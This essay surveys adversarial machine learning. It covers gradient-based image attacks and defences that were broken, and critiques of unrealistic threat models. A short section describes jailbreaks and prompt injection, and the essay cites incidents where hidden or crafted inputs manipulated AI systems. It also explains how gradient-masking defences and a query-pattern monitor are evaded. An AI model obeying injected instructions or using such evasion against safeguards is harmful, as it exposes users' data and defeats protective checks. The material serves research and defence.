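# Should research on adversarial attacks and defences continue, and should it be published?

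## What adversarial attacks and defences are

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people can deliberately make machine-learning systems fail, and how to stop them. For example, a spammer might reword an email until a filter lets it through, or a researcher might alter a photograph by amounts too small to see until an image classifier (a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories) gives the wrong answer. The field is older than modern neural networks, but most of its thousands of papers date from after 2013. Researchers in the field now disagree about how much of that work is worth doing and how much of it should be published.

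Two papers from 2013 started modern research on adversarial attacks. One of them, *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017, first presented in 2013), came from computer security. It attacked programs that detect malicious PDF files by counting keywords. Removing content from a PDF tends to break the file, while adding content is easy, so the paper allowed the attacker only to add. Five to ten extra keywords almost always got a malicious file past the simplest kind of detector.

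In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported that for every network and image they tried, they could compute a barely perceptible change that made the network mislabel the image. They called the altered images "adversarial examples". Random noise was much less effective. Networks still correctly labelled about half of the handwritten digits that had so much random noise a person could hardly read them, but none of the adversarial digits, whose distortion was roughly a sixteenth as large. Many of the adversarial examples also misled other networks, including some trained on entirely different data.

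The best-known example is probably an altered photograph of a cat. Athalye, in *A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples*, started from a photograph that Google's Inception v3 classifier correctly labelled as a tabby cat, and changed each colour value by at most 2 parts in 255. The new picture looks the same, but the classifier labels it guacamole. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, gives the classifier's confidence in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* as 88% for the cat before the change and 99% for guacamole after it. Carlini also says of the image, "This is not a real threat." Nobody gains anything from having a cat labelled as guacamole, but the example shows how easily someone can push a model that works well on ordinary pictures into an arbitrary mistake.

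### The attacker's problem

Write x for the image, as a long list of numbers, and y for its correct label. The model is f. The loss L is a number that is large when the model's output disagrees with the label and small when it agrees. The attacker picks a list of changes δ, one for each number in x, so as to

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and ε is the limit on it. There are several ways to measure size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number, the ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, and ℓ0 counts how many numbers changed. Researchers call changes limited in any of these ways ℓp-bounded perturbations. The limit stands in for the requirement that the picture still shows a cat, which is harder to express mathematically.

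The noisy digits suggest that random changes don't work, so an attacker uses the gradient of the loss, as training does. For each number that can be varied, the gradient gives how fast the loss rises as that number increases. In training, those numbers are the network's weights (its internal parameters), and the training program nudges each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input. The attacker then nudges each pixel value in the direction that raises the loss, pulls back any value that has moved more than ε from where it started, and repeats these steps.

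This procedure is called projected gradient descent. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued that it is about as strong as any attack that uses only gradients. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and the runs kept ending at nearly the same loss.

Athalye's attack on the cat image is targeted, meaning that the attacker picks the wrong label in advance. It therefore lowers the loss for "guacamole" instead of raising the loss for "cat". The classifier's probability for guacamole, calculated from the loss values Athalye printed, rose from about 1.5% after ten steps to about 56% after twenty and 97% after thirty.

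But turning the altered picture slightly changes the label back to tabby cat, as labsix's *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (2017) showed. The group then searched for changes that would survive rotation, zoom and blur, and 3D-printed a turtle that the classifier labelled a rifle from every viewpoint.

### Why small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained adversarial examples with simple arithmetic in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products to get a score, and decides by whether the score is above or below zero. Suppose it classifies colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. Each pixel has a red, green and blue value, so there are 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 inputs, each between 0 and 1. Suppose also that the weights have an average absolute size of 0.01, and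 that the attacker may change each input by at most 8/255, or eight steps on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels.

To raise the score as far as possible, the attacker moves every input by the full 8/255, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Every one of these moves pushes the score the same way. On average each contributes 8/255 × 0.01, or about 0.0003, which is nothing much. But there are 3,072 of them:

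8/255 × 0.01 × 3,072 ≈ 0.96.

So the attacker can flip the decision on any image whose score is less than 0.96 below zero, without visibly changing any single input. Random noise of the same strength barely changes the score, because the effects of the individual changes mostly cancel out. If the direction of each change were chosen by coin toss, and every weight had a size of exactly 0.01, the score would typically shift by about 0.017.

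The total shift an attacker can cause also grows with the number of inputs. Athalye's cat picture has 268,203 inputs, so at the same average weight and limit the shift would be about 84. Goodfellow and colleagues tried the attack on a real linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. With a much looser limit of 0.25 per input, the attack raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%, and the digits were still readable.

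They also argued that deep networks fail for the same reason, because these networks are nearly linear around any given image. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and found that an image and its adversarial version do not lie in the same linear region of the network. The network was less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The arithmetic above therefore proves that having many inputs is enough to make a simple model vulnerable, but it is much weaker evidence about why deep networks fail.

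### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

No experiment can disprove the claim that a model is robust unless the claim specifies the attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) says every defence should come with a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The right threat model depends on the task. For images, it usually limits the size of the change, but for malware the size hardly matters as long as the altered program still does its damage.

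The same is true of the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack achieves its stated goal. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers attacks on systems acting in the physical world, warns against comparing these rates across threat models, because making a system fail in any way is a different risk from making it do one particular thing.

The main distinction in attacker knowledge is between white-box access, where the attacker has the model's weights and the details of its defence, and black-box access, where the attacker can only send inputs and see the answers. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds grey-box access, which falls between the two, and no-box access, which gives the attacker less than black-box. Researchers have usually tested defences with white-box access because it allows the strongest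 attacks and so measures a defence most accurately.

Hiding the weights offers limited protection. Biggio and colleagues also tested an attacker who had never seen the detector's weights or training data, but who could collect 100 PDF files and have the detector label them. The attacker trained a copy of the detector on those labels, then altered files to fool the copy. These files got past the original detector nearly as often as files made with full knowledge of it. Carlini and colleagues therefore borrow Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, under which defenders assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, and keep secret only something small and easy to replace, such as a key.

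### Defences

Adversarial training is the most obvious defence. During training, the developer attacks the model, adds the attacked inputs to the data with their correct labels, and keeps doing so as the model changes. Goodfellow and colleagues used it on handwritten digits in 2014 and cut the error rate on attacked images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise instead left the error at 86% or above. Mądry and colleagues put the idea as one problem inside another. The attacker picks δ to make the loss as large as possible, and the developer picks the weights θ to make that worst loss as small as possible on average:

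minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Their 2017 networks correctly classified 89% of handwritten digits under attack, and 46% of attacked images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten categories. They took this as a sign that secure networks were within reach. But in Carlini's account, the best accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images rose steadily until about 2020 and then flattened for the next four years. Researchers still study small changes to images as a subject in their own right, for example in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

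Adversarial training does not guarantee robustness, because a model that withstands one attack may still fail against another. A certified defence comes with a proof that no change to the input within a stated limit can alter the output.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out one such method in full. Take any classifier, feed it many copies of the image with random Gaussian noise on top, and return the label that comes up most often. If the top label has probability p₁ and the runner-up p₂, and the noise has standard deviation σ, then no change with an ℓ2 size below

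R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can alter the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the guaranteed radius is about 0.64. In practice the probabilities are estimates from sampling, so the guarantee holds with very high probability instead of certainty.

Smoothing reduced accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand categories, one smoothed classifier was right on 67% of unaltered images and provably right on 49% under any change of size up to 0.5. A change of that size could shift one colour value by half its range or shift many values slightly. For changes of size up to 3, the best certified accuracy was 12%. In 2019, no other certified defence worked on ImageNet.

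Defences that have no proof of robustness must be tested against strong attacks. Carlini and colleagues insist on adaptive attacks, which the tester designs with knowledge of the particular defence. Some defences, for instance, distort the gradient that the usual attack follows, so the attack fails even though the harmful inputs still exist. An attacker who knows about the distortion can find those inputs by estimating the gradient from the model's outputs or by choosing a different loss. Many published defences later failed because their inventors had tested them only against off-the-shelf attacks.

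Such lengths are necessary because a system can hold up against typical attempts (average-case robustness) but fail against the best possible one (worst-case robustness). Suppose a system fails once in a billion inputs. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching even one failure, but an adversary can search for one deliberately. Some people with no interest in attackers study attacks for the same reason: if someone trying hard to cause a failure can't do it, chance probably won't either.

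### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Since chatbots became common, much of the field has moved to language models. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, has separate chapters on attacks against predictive systems, such as classifiers, and attacks against generative systems.

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model produce content its safeguards are meant to block, such as instructions for a weapon. The attacker is normally the user. In a prompt injection, someone else attacks the user by hiding instructions in material the model reads for the user, such as a web page or an email. The model then follows those instructions, for example by sending private data to a stranger. The NIST taxonomy calls this indirect prompt injection.

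Both differ from the guacamole cat in ways that matter for research, which *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper about the state of the field, describes. One difference is that the change to the input has no natural size limit. Image attacks need a limit to be interesting, because replacing a cat with a dog and getting "dog" is no achievement. But a model should never give out bomb instructions whatever the input says, so an attacker can use any text at all.

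Success is also hard to define. A wrong label is easy to identify, but whether an answer is harmful is a matter of judgement, and researchers mostly use another language model to make it, which introduces its own mistakes. Prompt injection is somewhat easier to assess, since researchers can check whether the model sent the email. Attacks on text are also hard to find automatically. Text is made of separate words, and a word can't be changed by 2/255 as a pixel can, so following the gradient works badly. Rando and colleagues report that human experts often find stronger attacks than automated search does. A defender therefore has no dependable way to compute the worst case.

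### Three reasons for not publishing

Someone who says that a paper on attacks should not be published may mean that it teaches nothing new. Everyone in the field already knows that language models can be jailbroken, so another example may add nothing to what readers know unless the paper explains why it works.

A different complaint is that the paper has no bearing on real security, because no actual attacker would want what it achieves or work under its assumptions. A paper can still advance scientific understanding without affecting security, and the reverse is also possible. The cat picture threatened nobody but taught researchers a great deal. A familiar trick that works on a newly released product may teach them little, yet the company selling the product urgently needs to know about it. Rando and colleagues accept both scientific understanding and real-world security as reasons for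 doing adversarial research, and want researchers to state which one each paper serves.

The remaining objection is that the paper could do harm, because the attack works on a system in use and publishing it would give it to people who intend to use it. This conflicts with the complaint about real security, because an attack that no real attacker could use is not very dangerous to publish. It is compatible with the complaint about novelty, since a method can be familiar to researchers and still be useful to a criminal. Coordinated disclosure partly addresses this objection, but not the others. The researcher tells the developer first and publishes after an agreed delay, which gives the developer time to fix the flaw if a fix exists.

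## The 2018 critique of unrealistic threat models

Researchers in the field have long complained that attack papers have little to do with real security. The best-known statement of this complaint is *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, which Justin Gilmer, Ryan Adams, Ian Goodfellow, David Andersen and George Dahl posted in July 2018. It argued that most papers on defences studied toy games with no connection to any specific security problem. Goodfellow's involvement mattered because he was one of the field's founders, having co-written both the 2013 paper that named adversarial examples and the 2014 paper that tried to explain them.

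Gilmer and colleagues objected to how researchers justified their experiments, not to the experiments themselves. A typical paper opened with a warning about self-driving cars or malware, then tested its defence against an attacker who could change each colour value in a photograph by only a few parts in 255. It was unclear who such an attacker would be or why they would accept that limit.

### What an attacker may change

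To answer this, they sorted attackers into five classes by what each may submit to the system, roughly from most to least restricted.

| Class | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, altered so slightly that people can't tell it from the original | The cat that a classifier labels guacamole |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, altered in any way that keeps its content | A pirated football broadcast, cropped to get past a copyright filter |
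| Non-suspicious input | Anything that a person nearby would find unremarkable | A recording that sounds harmless but sets off a voice assistant |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that still does the attacker's job | Spam or malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Whatever a thief holds up to the face lock of a stolen phone |

In the first two classes the attacker must start from an input someone else supplies, while in the other three the attacker chooses it. Almost all research on defences concerned the first class, and an ℓp limit only roughly approximates even that class. For example, shifting a detailed photograph sideways by one pixel can change most of its colour values considerably without anyone noticing.

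### Easier attacks

Gilmer and colleagues then examined the scenarios used in papers to explain why small changes were dangerous. In the most popular one, an attacker puts carefully designed marks on a stop sign, and a self-driving car misreads it and drives into a junction. But the attacker could knock the sign over or cover it up instead. A car that is safe enough for the road must already cope with missing signs and with other drivers who ignore stop signs.

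In another story, a speeding driver adds invisible dots to a licence plate so that the camera's software misreads it. The driver could instead buy a clear spray meant to make the plate overexposed in any photograph. The dots might not help much anyway, since a failed reading could send the picture to a human, who would see a normal plate. In the case of a security camera that looks for banned people, the attacker also has to fool the guard if one is watching the screen, and a good mask would do that better than a pattern only the software responds to.

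Malware doesn't have to resemble any original, so its author can rewrite as much of it as they like. Criminals already get malware past antivirus software without machine learning, by using cheap off-the-shelf "packing" tools that scramble a program's contents.

The simplest alternative is to keep submitting ordinary inputs until the system gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues called the test-set attack. This works on any system that makes mistakes, provided the attacker can use whichever mistake turns up. A defence can make this attack easier by lowering the system's accuracy on ordinary inputs. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with and without adversarial training. The ordinary version correctly labelled 93.07% of unaltered images and the adversarially trained one 82.60%. Someone submitting random photographs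 would therefore need about 14 tries on average to find an error in the ordinary network, but about 6 in the adversarially trained one. AI Village, a community of security researchers, similarly warned in comments to NIST that models built to resist adversarial attacks are often less secure.

Gilmer and colleagues wrote that they "were unable to find a compelling example that required indistinguishability". They didn't conclude that research on defences should stop, but they wanted each paper with a security motive to state and justify a realistic threat model, ideally starting from attacks that people have carried out on a real system. They wanted researchers with a different motive, such as understanding how models generalise, to state that motive and drop the stop sign scenario.

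### The case for a simple problem

A good reply to this critique is that small perturbations were a deliberately simple problem, and a science ought to start with simple problems. Because the limit on the perturbations' size is exact, researchers can compare results between laboratories and sometimes prove them. *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?*, a forum post on the 2018 paper, suggests that this simplicity may also explain why the work became so popular, since the problem fits in one short equation and needs no knowledge of any application.

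If researchers can't build a model that resists tiny changes, they also can't build one that resists everything a real attacker might try, including large changes. A model that recognised every picture a person would call a cat would recognise the guacamole cat too.

Resisting small perturbations is necessary for general robustness, but far from sufficient. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the best defences against small perturbations worked essentially by training on the chosen measure of size, and the benefit did not seem to carry over to other kinds of change. A developer could make years of progress on small perturbations without getting closer to general robustness. The argument from necessity also applies only to a model that has to resist attackers on its own. If something else in the system stops the attacker, the model may not need to be robust at all.

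Carlini, whose work on evaluating defences had done much to set the field's standards, was also impatient by 2022. In a talk that year, *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini compared what image generators could do in 2014 and 2022, then compared attacks on classifiers from 2013 and 2022, ending the second comparison with a sad face. Carlini listed general reliability, resistance to worst-case attacks and resistance to practical attacks as possible reasons for the research, and wrote "we still have a chance!" only beside the last. The slides also include the question "Who even is the adversary here?" and a call for more attacks and defences on practical systems.

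### What real attackers do

Several groups have tried to find out whether real attackers use the field's methods. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues began *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023) after a seminar in July 2022 where people from industry kept remarking that "real attackers guess". The team first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms involving AI, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples or by anyone computing gradients.

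They then asked a security company for data from its working detector of phishing sites, the fake login pages that steal passwords. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes how the newest of these detectors check whether a page looks like a well-known brand's site. In July 2022 alone, the company's detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 pages, which experts had to sort by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. In a small subset of the rest, Apruzzese and colleagues found deliberate tricks, all decades old. Eykholt and colleagues list blurring, cropping and misspelling among these tricks.

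This is good evidence that simple tricks work. It is weaker evidence that nobody uses gradients, because the company selected pages that its detector had flagged as uncertain. A successful gradient attack often leaves a model very confident in the wrong answer, as with the guacamole cat, so a phishing page made that way could have passed as harmless without reaching the experts. Apruzzese and colleagues write that real attackers may compute gradients, "but we cannot prove it (yet)".

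Their other evidence helps explain why an attacker might not bother. Facebook's spam detector has four layers, and several of its checks involve no machine learning. The first layers block anyone acting at scale, including anyone sending thousands of test queries. Deep learning is used mostly in the last layer. Few messages reach that layer and its verdict is delayed, so a spammer may never learn that a neural network was involved.

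A 2021 contest in evading phishing detectors also showed that counting queries, the usual way to measure an attack's cost, can be badly misleading. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, but the third-placed team was the first to submit its solution and the winners were the last. Both teams relied entirely on their knowledge of phishing. Criminals pay for skilled people's time, so the third-placed team's attack might well cost them less.

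Academic papers have mostly left out such costs. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 1,549 papers accepted at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021 and found 88 on adversarial machine learning. Of these, 78 covered only deep learning. Just three gave any cost in dollars, and none counted human effort.

More recent evidence supports the same conclusion, though some of it is not independent. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which is about software that monitors network traffic for break-ins, says there is no concrete evidence that a real attacker has ever used gradients to evade detection. However, it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this rather than reporting a new search. Its own argument is that outsiders can't obtain the gradients of such a system and usually can't query it.

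In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) sorted the 148 incidents added to the AI Incident Database between May and July 2026 into ten groups, from deepfake scams to robotaxi crashes. None of the groups is for inputs altered by small perturbations, but some incidents did involve manipulated inputs. Someone reportedly hid a prompt injection in a petition to a Brazilian labour court to try to manipulate an AI system called Galileu. A user of the social network X reportedly got a trading bot linked to the chatbot Grok to transfer $200,000 in tokens.

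The database can't show how common any kind of attack is. Atherton warns that its contents partly reflect what the editors chose to research, and unnoticed attacks are never reported. Still, the two cases fit the 2018 critique rather well. The court petition comes closest to needing an invisible change, since the instruction was hidden. But the document only had to look like an ordinary petition, not be indistinguishable from some original, which makes it a non-suspicious input.

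Attackers may be able to exploit a weakness that researchers found with gradients, even if they don't compute gradients themselves. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), the kind of practical study Carlini had asked for, accepts that real adversaries may not compute gradients. They might instead make random changes, keep whichever works best and repeat. The gradient mostly shows attackers where to look, so working without it takes more effort.

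### When the attack assumes a break-in

Eykholt and colleagues asked whether published attacks would work outside the laboratory. Two of them, Kevin Eykholt and Amir Rahmati, had helped write a well-known 2018 paper on fooling classifiers with altered stop signs. They now cite that paper as an example of an attack that assumes extremely privileged access to the model.

Their main case is a 2023 paper from USENIX Security, a leading conference, about hospital records. Hospitals use machine learning to spot staff who open patients' files without good reason. In the attack, a doctor or nurse first opens other files, chosen so that the detector doesn't flag the one they want. The attacker has the detector's weights and knows some or all of the hospital's access log.

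Eykholt and colleagues ask how a nurse would get the weights, which the IT department presumably holds, or send the model many test queries without anyone noticing. They also examine the access log, which records 82,498 accesses in an average week. In the partial-knowledge version of the attack, the attacker knows 30% of them, or about 24,700. A physician sees around 20 patients a day, so even one working all seven days would see about 140 accesses at first hand, counting one per patient. A visit may involve opening several files, but even at ten accesses per patient the physician would know only 1,400. The attack would need help from someone in IT, and that person could probably bypass the detector altogether.

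They also examined four cases from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In three, the service was designed to let outsiders query the model as often as they liked. In the fourth, the facial recognition company Clearview AI had left source code and credentials exposed on a badly configured server. Only one of the four was an actual crime. Two fraudsters in China got past the facial recognition in a tax system without making imperceptible changes to any image. They used photographs, a deepfake app and a modified phone that fed the images straight to the software.

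The cryptographer Bruce Schneier argues more generally in *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* that complicated mathematical attacks make good academic papers, as they did in cryptography in the 1990s, but that attackers will probably get into most machine-learning systems through insecure software.

### Protecting the system instead of the model

If attackers have to probe a system before they can fool it, the owner can watch for the probing. Eykholt and colleagues tested this with a monitor that compares each new query with the previous 50 and raises an alarm if two are too similar. An attacker searching for an adversarial example sends many nearly identical images, while ordinary users don't. A black-box attack on the adversarially trained network succeeded in all 100 trials without the monitor, after about 72 queries on average, but in only 13 with it. The monitor raised no false alarms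 on three collections of ordinary data, one of them with 117,577 photographs of landmarks.

An attacker can send harmless pictures between the suspicious ones to push the earlier queries out of the monitor's memory. With long enough gaps, the attack almost always succeeded again. This takes many more queries and some guesswork about the length of the memory, so the monitor does slow the attacker down. It doesn't stop someone who uses unremarkable queries to train a copy of the model and attacks the copy instead, as Biggio and colleagues did. In a 2022 talk, Carlini presented a 2019 defence that also gave the user the message "You are being evil", and said, "I don't believe this defense actually works."

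The broadest argument for protecting systems in other ways comes from Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, a survey that appeared in its final form in 2025. They start with a simple model of costs. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, z the accuracy a company loses by making it robust, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. Assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, that the robust model does as well on attacks as on anything else, and that all mistakes cost the same. The ordinary model's error rate is then (1 − p)(1 − A) + p, and the robust model's is 1 − A + z. The two are equal when

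z = A × p.

If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth having. That threshold leaves out the cost of training, which Raff and colleagues say can rise a hundredfold or more.

The networks that Eykholt and colleagues trained fall far short of that. Adversarial training cost them 10.47 percentage points of ordinary accuracy. It raised accuracy under a white-box attack from 2.25% to 51.59%, a gain of 49.34 points. Robustness therefore pays when

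p × 49.34 × (cost of a successful attack) > (1 − p) × 10.47 × (cost of an ordinary mistake).

If a successful attack costs the same as an ordinary mistake, more than 17% of all inputs would have to be attacks for a robust model to be worthwhile. Few systems face that many. But if a successful attack costs a hundred times as much, about 0.2% is enough. Such ratios are plausible. Raff and colleagues give the example of a bank that wrongly approves a loan. The bank can take an ordinary borrower to court, but a fraudster may have already moved the money abroad. So the case against robust models depends heavily on what the attacker stands to gain.

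Raff and colleagues next considered nine combinations of attack and attacker knowledge. The attacks were evasion (using adversarial examples), poisoning (tampering with training data) and inversion (extracting the data or the model itself), each with white-box, grey-box or black-box access. They rated only two of the nine, evasion with grey-box access and evasion with black-box access, as realistic threats that call for a robust model. They called white-box attacks impractical because someone with that much access usually has easier options. For example, a person who can secretly alter a hospital scan to change a diagnosis could more easily alter the written record. They say these ratings are their own judgements about an average company.

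Raff and colleagues also went through eight supposedly real-world cases, mostly from MITRE ATLAS. Criminals stole money in only one of them, the Chinese tax fraud, which took some $77 million. They say that registering people in person and issuing them cryptographic keys would have prevented it. For other systems, they suggest requiring a credit card before anyone can send queries, retraining the model every few months so that old attacks stop working, and having people check a random sample of its decisions. The company can also use the random checks to estimate p, which it otherwise has to guess.

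One case did call for a robust model. The antivirus company Cylance sold a detector with a built-in list of signs that a file was harmless. Researchers extracted the list from the product and added text from it to malicious files, which the detector then passed as safe. Cylance could not hide its model behind a login or limit the number of queries, because anyone could buy the software and take it apart. Spammers had already used much the same trick. AI Village traces it to a 2003 attack on the spam filter of the security company Sophos, which it thinks was probably the first attack on any AI product.

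Raff and colleagues make further exceptions for governments, banks and companies whose models other businesses build into their own products. They also expect that as a company closes the easier routes of attack, fooling the model will eventually become the easiest one left, so they want every company to include robustness in its long-term plans. They defend the basic research even if no such attack ever happens, as a way to study what models learn and why, though they don't expect it to do much for the security of systems in use.

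## Published defences that were broken

Researchers can study small perturbations whether or not criminals would use them, but a defence against such perturbations should still stop them. Outsiders who tested published defences repeatedly found that they failed, and people who doubt the field's progress mostly cite those tests.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) is one of the most thorough studies of such defences. It examined the nine defences at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose inventors claimed robustness against a white-box attacker without proving it. Seven of them relied on making the gradient useless to the attacker, which left the adversarial examples in place. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partly, while staying within the limits on the attacker that the inventors had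 chosen.

### How a useless gradient looks like robustness

Projected gradient descent searches for adversarial examples by following a gradient. If a defence spoils that gradient, the search fails even if adversarial examples exist, and a tester may conclude that there are none.

The linear classifier described earlier shows how this happens. An attacker who moved each of its 3,072 inputs by 8/255 could shift its score by about 0.96. If a defence rounds every input to the nearest tenth before the classifier receives it, nudging an input from 0.42 to 0.4201 changes nothing, because both round to 0.4. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, so an attack that follows it never changes the input, and the classifier appears perfectly robust.

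In fact it is about as vulnerable as before. If the input values are evenly spread, a move of 8/255 (about 0.0314) carries about 31.4% of them over a rounding boundary, and each one that crosses changes by a full 0.1. With an average weight of 0.01, the total shift in the score is

0.314 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 3,072 ≈ 0.96,

the same as without the rounding.

The attacker only needs the right direction in which to change each input, and Athalye and colleagues found a simple way to get it. Their attack, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), runs the whole defence forwards, including the rounding, to get the classifier's output for an image. When it works backwards to compute the gradient, it treats the rounding step as if it had returned its input unchanged. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but following it over many steps still leads to adversarial examples.

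Other defences use randomness to make the gradient unreliable. If a defence randomly resizes or shifts each image, the gradient changes every time, so a single sample may point in almost any direction. The attacker can average the gradient over many random draws. The same averaging made the 3D-printed turtle fool a classifier from every viewpoint.

A defence can also pass the image through a network repeatedly, for instance to clean it up. The gradient through such a chain is a product with one factor per pass. If each factor were 0.5, fifty passes would multiply the gradient by about 10⁻¹⁵, making it too small to guide the attack. Athalye and colleagues avoided the chain by searching only among images that the cleaning step leaves unchanged.

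A defence's designers can make its gradients less useful to attackers by accident, so the paper lists signs of this. An attack that takes one large step may beat one that takes many small steps. An attacker without the weights may do better than one who has them, even though anyone who has the weights can ignore them. Random guessing may find adversarial examples that the gradient search missed. Loosening the limit on the change may not make the attack succeed more often, and removing the limit may still leave the success rate below 100%.

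After the new attacks, four of the seven defences classified 0% of images correctly, and the others 5%, 9% and 55%. These figures are for the defences without the adversarial training that some of them also used. Two other defences did not rely on spoiled gradients. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, about what their paper had reported, and a variant of adversarial training kept 15% against smaller perturbations.

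### Thirteen more in 2020

Inventors responded by testing their defences harder. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report that almost none of the defences published in 2017 were tested against an adaptive attack, compared with about a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. To find out whether the better testing had produced better defences, they picked thirteen from three leading machine-learning conferences, taking only one where several shared an idea, and broke them all.

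This is strong evidence because they chose the defences before attacking them and reported every result. They also sent their findings to the inventors. The inventors of twelve defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth never replied.

The inventors had attacked their own defences, but often with attacks designed for other defences. Tramèr and colleagues used only well-known tools, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. One defence, k-Winners-Take-All, kept only the largest values in each layer of the network and set the rest to zero. Its inventors meant this to destroy the gradient, because even a tiny change to the image would alter which values were kept. In other cases, inventors had combined a new idea with adversarial training and got less robustness than adversarial training gives by itself.

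In a blog post about the same project, *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, Carlini (2020) wrote that he had at first expected the answer to be "undeniably". Ten of the thirteen papers included an adaptive attack, which Carlini counted as real progress. But the defences failed in much the same way as those of 2018, even though their inventors had argued at length that spoiled gradients did not explain their results.

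### Sabre

The clearest case is Sabre, which Alec Diallo and Paul Patras presented in 2024 at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the top conferences in computer security. Sabre filters an image to remove noise, then passes it to an adversarially trained classifier. Diallo and Patras reported that it cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 11%.

*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) broke Sabre by changing one line of its published code. Sabre's filter had a good gradient, but the code that tested it used BPDA anyway, which replaced that gradient with a worse one. Removing BPDA reduced accuracy under attack to 0%.

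Diallo and Patras then released a second version, with a rounding step that their paper had not described. Ordinary rounding would have given a gradient of zero. They wrote a substitute that was supposed to have a useful one, and their code amounts to

r(x) = ⌊x⌋ + s − c·x,

where x is a pixel value measured in rounding steps, ⌊x⌋ is the whole number just below it, s is 1 when the value should round up and 0 otherwise, and c is a small constant. Plotted, this is a staircase that climbs to the right, but each step slopes slightly downwards. The gradient reflects only the slope of the steps, which is −c, and misses the jumps between them. A higher pixel value therefore tends to give a higher output, while the gradient indicates the opposite.

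The usual attack under an ℓ∞ limit uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so even when c is small, it moves every pixel a full step in the wrong direction. In Carlini's experience, this was "the single most extreme form of gradient masking" (a common name for spoiled gradients). This time Carlini fixed the attack by adding BPDA, and it then succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image. Carlini tested it on a model trained with the published code, because Diallo and Patras had not yet released their own trained model.

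On handwritten digits, the same attack succeeded only 21% of the time. Rounding does help there, because most of a digit's pixels are close to pure black or pure white, and a limited change can't push them past the midpoint. But researchers had reported in 2017 that rounding alone limits attacks to a 13% success rate, which is better than Sabre with rounding achieved.

The third version of Sabre's code rounded each value to one of eight levels. This made the gradient exactly zero, so Sabre appeared to keep 90% accuracy under attack. Carlini turned the rounding off while searching for adversarial inputs and back on for the final test, and accuracy fell to 0%.

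The fourth version had no rounding. Carlini showed how to break it in a 2024 talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. The classifier was right on 92% of unaltered images, and on 100% of the images in the demonstration under the attack that came with the code. An attack that is supposed to raise the loss had apparently made the model better. Carlini put a minus sign in front of the step size, which reversed the direction of the search, and accuracy fell to 5% (4% in the paper), worse than random guessing among ten categories. Carlini never worked out why the gradient pointed backwards in this version, but suggested that a change in how Diallo and Patras trained the model might be the cause.

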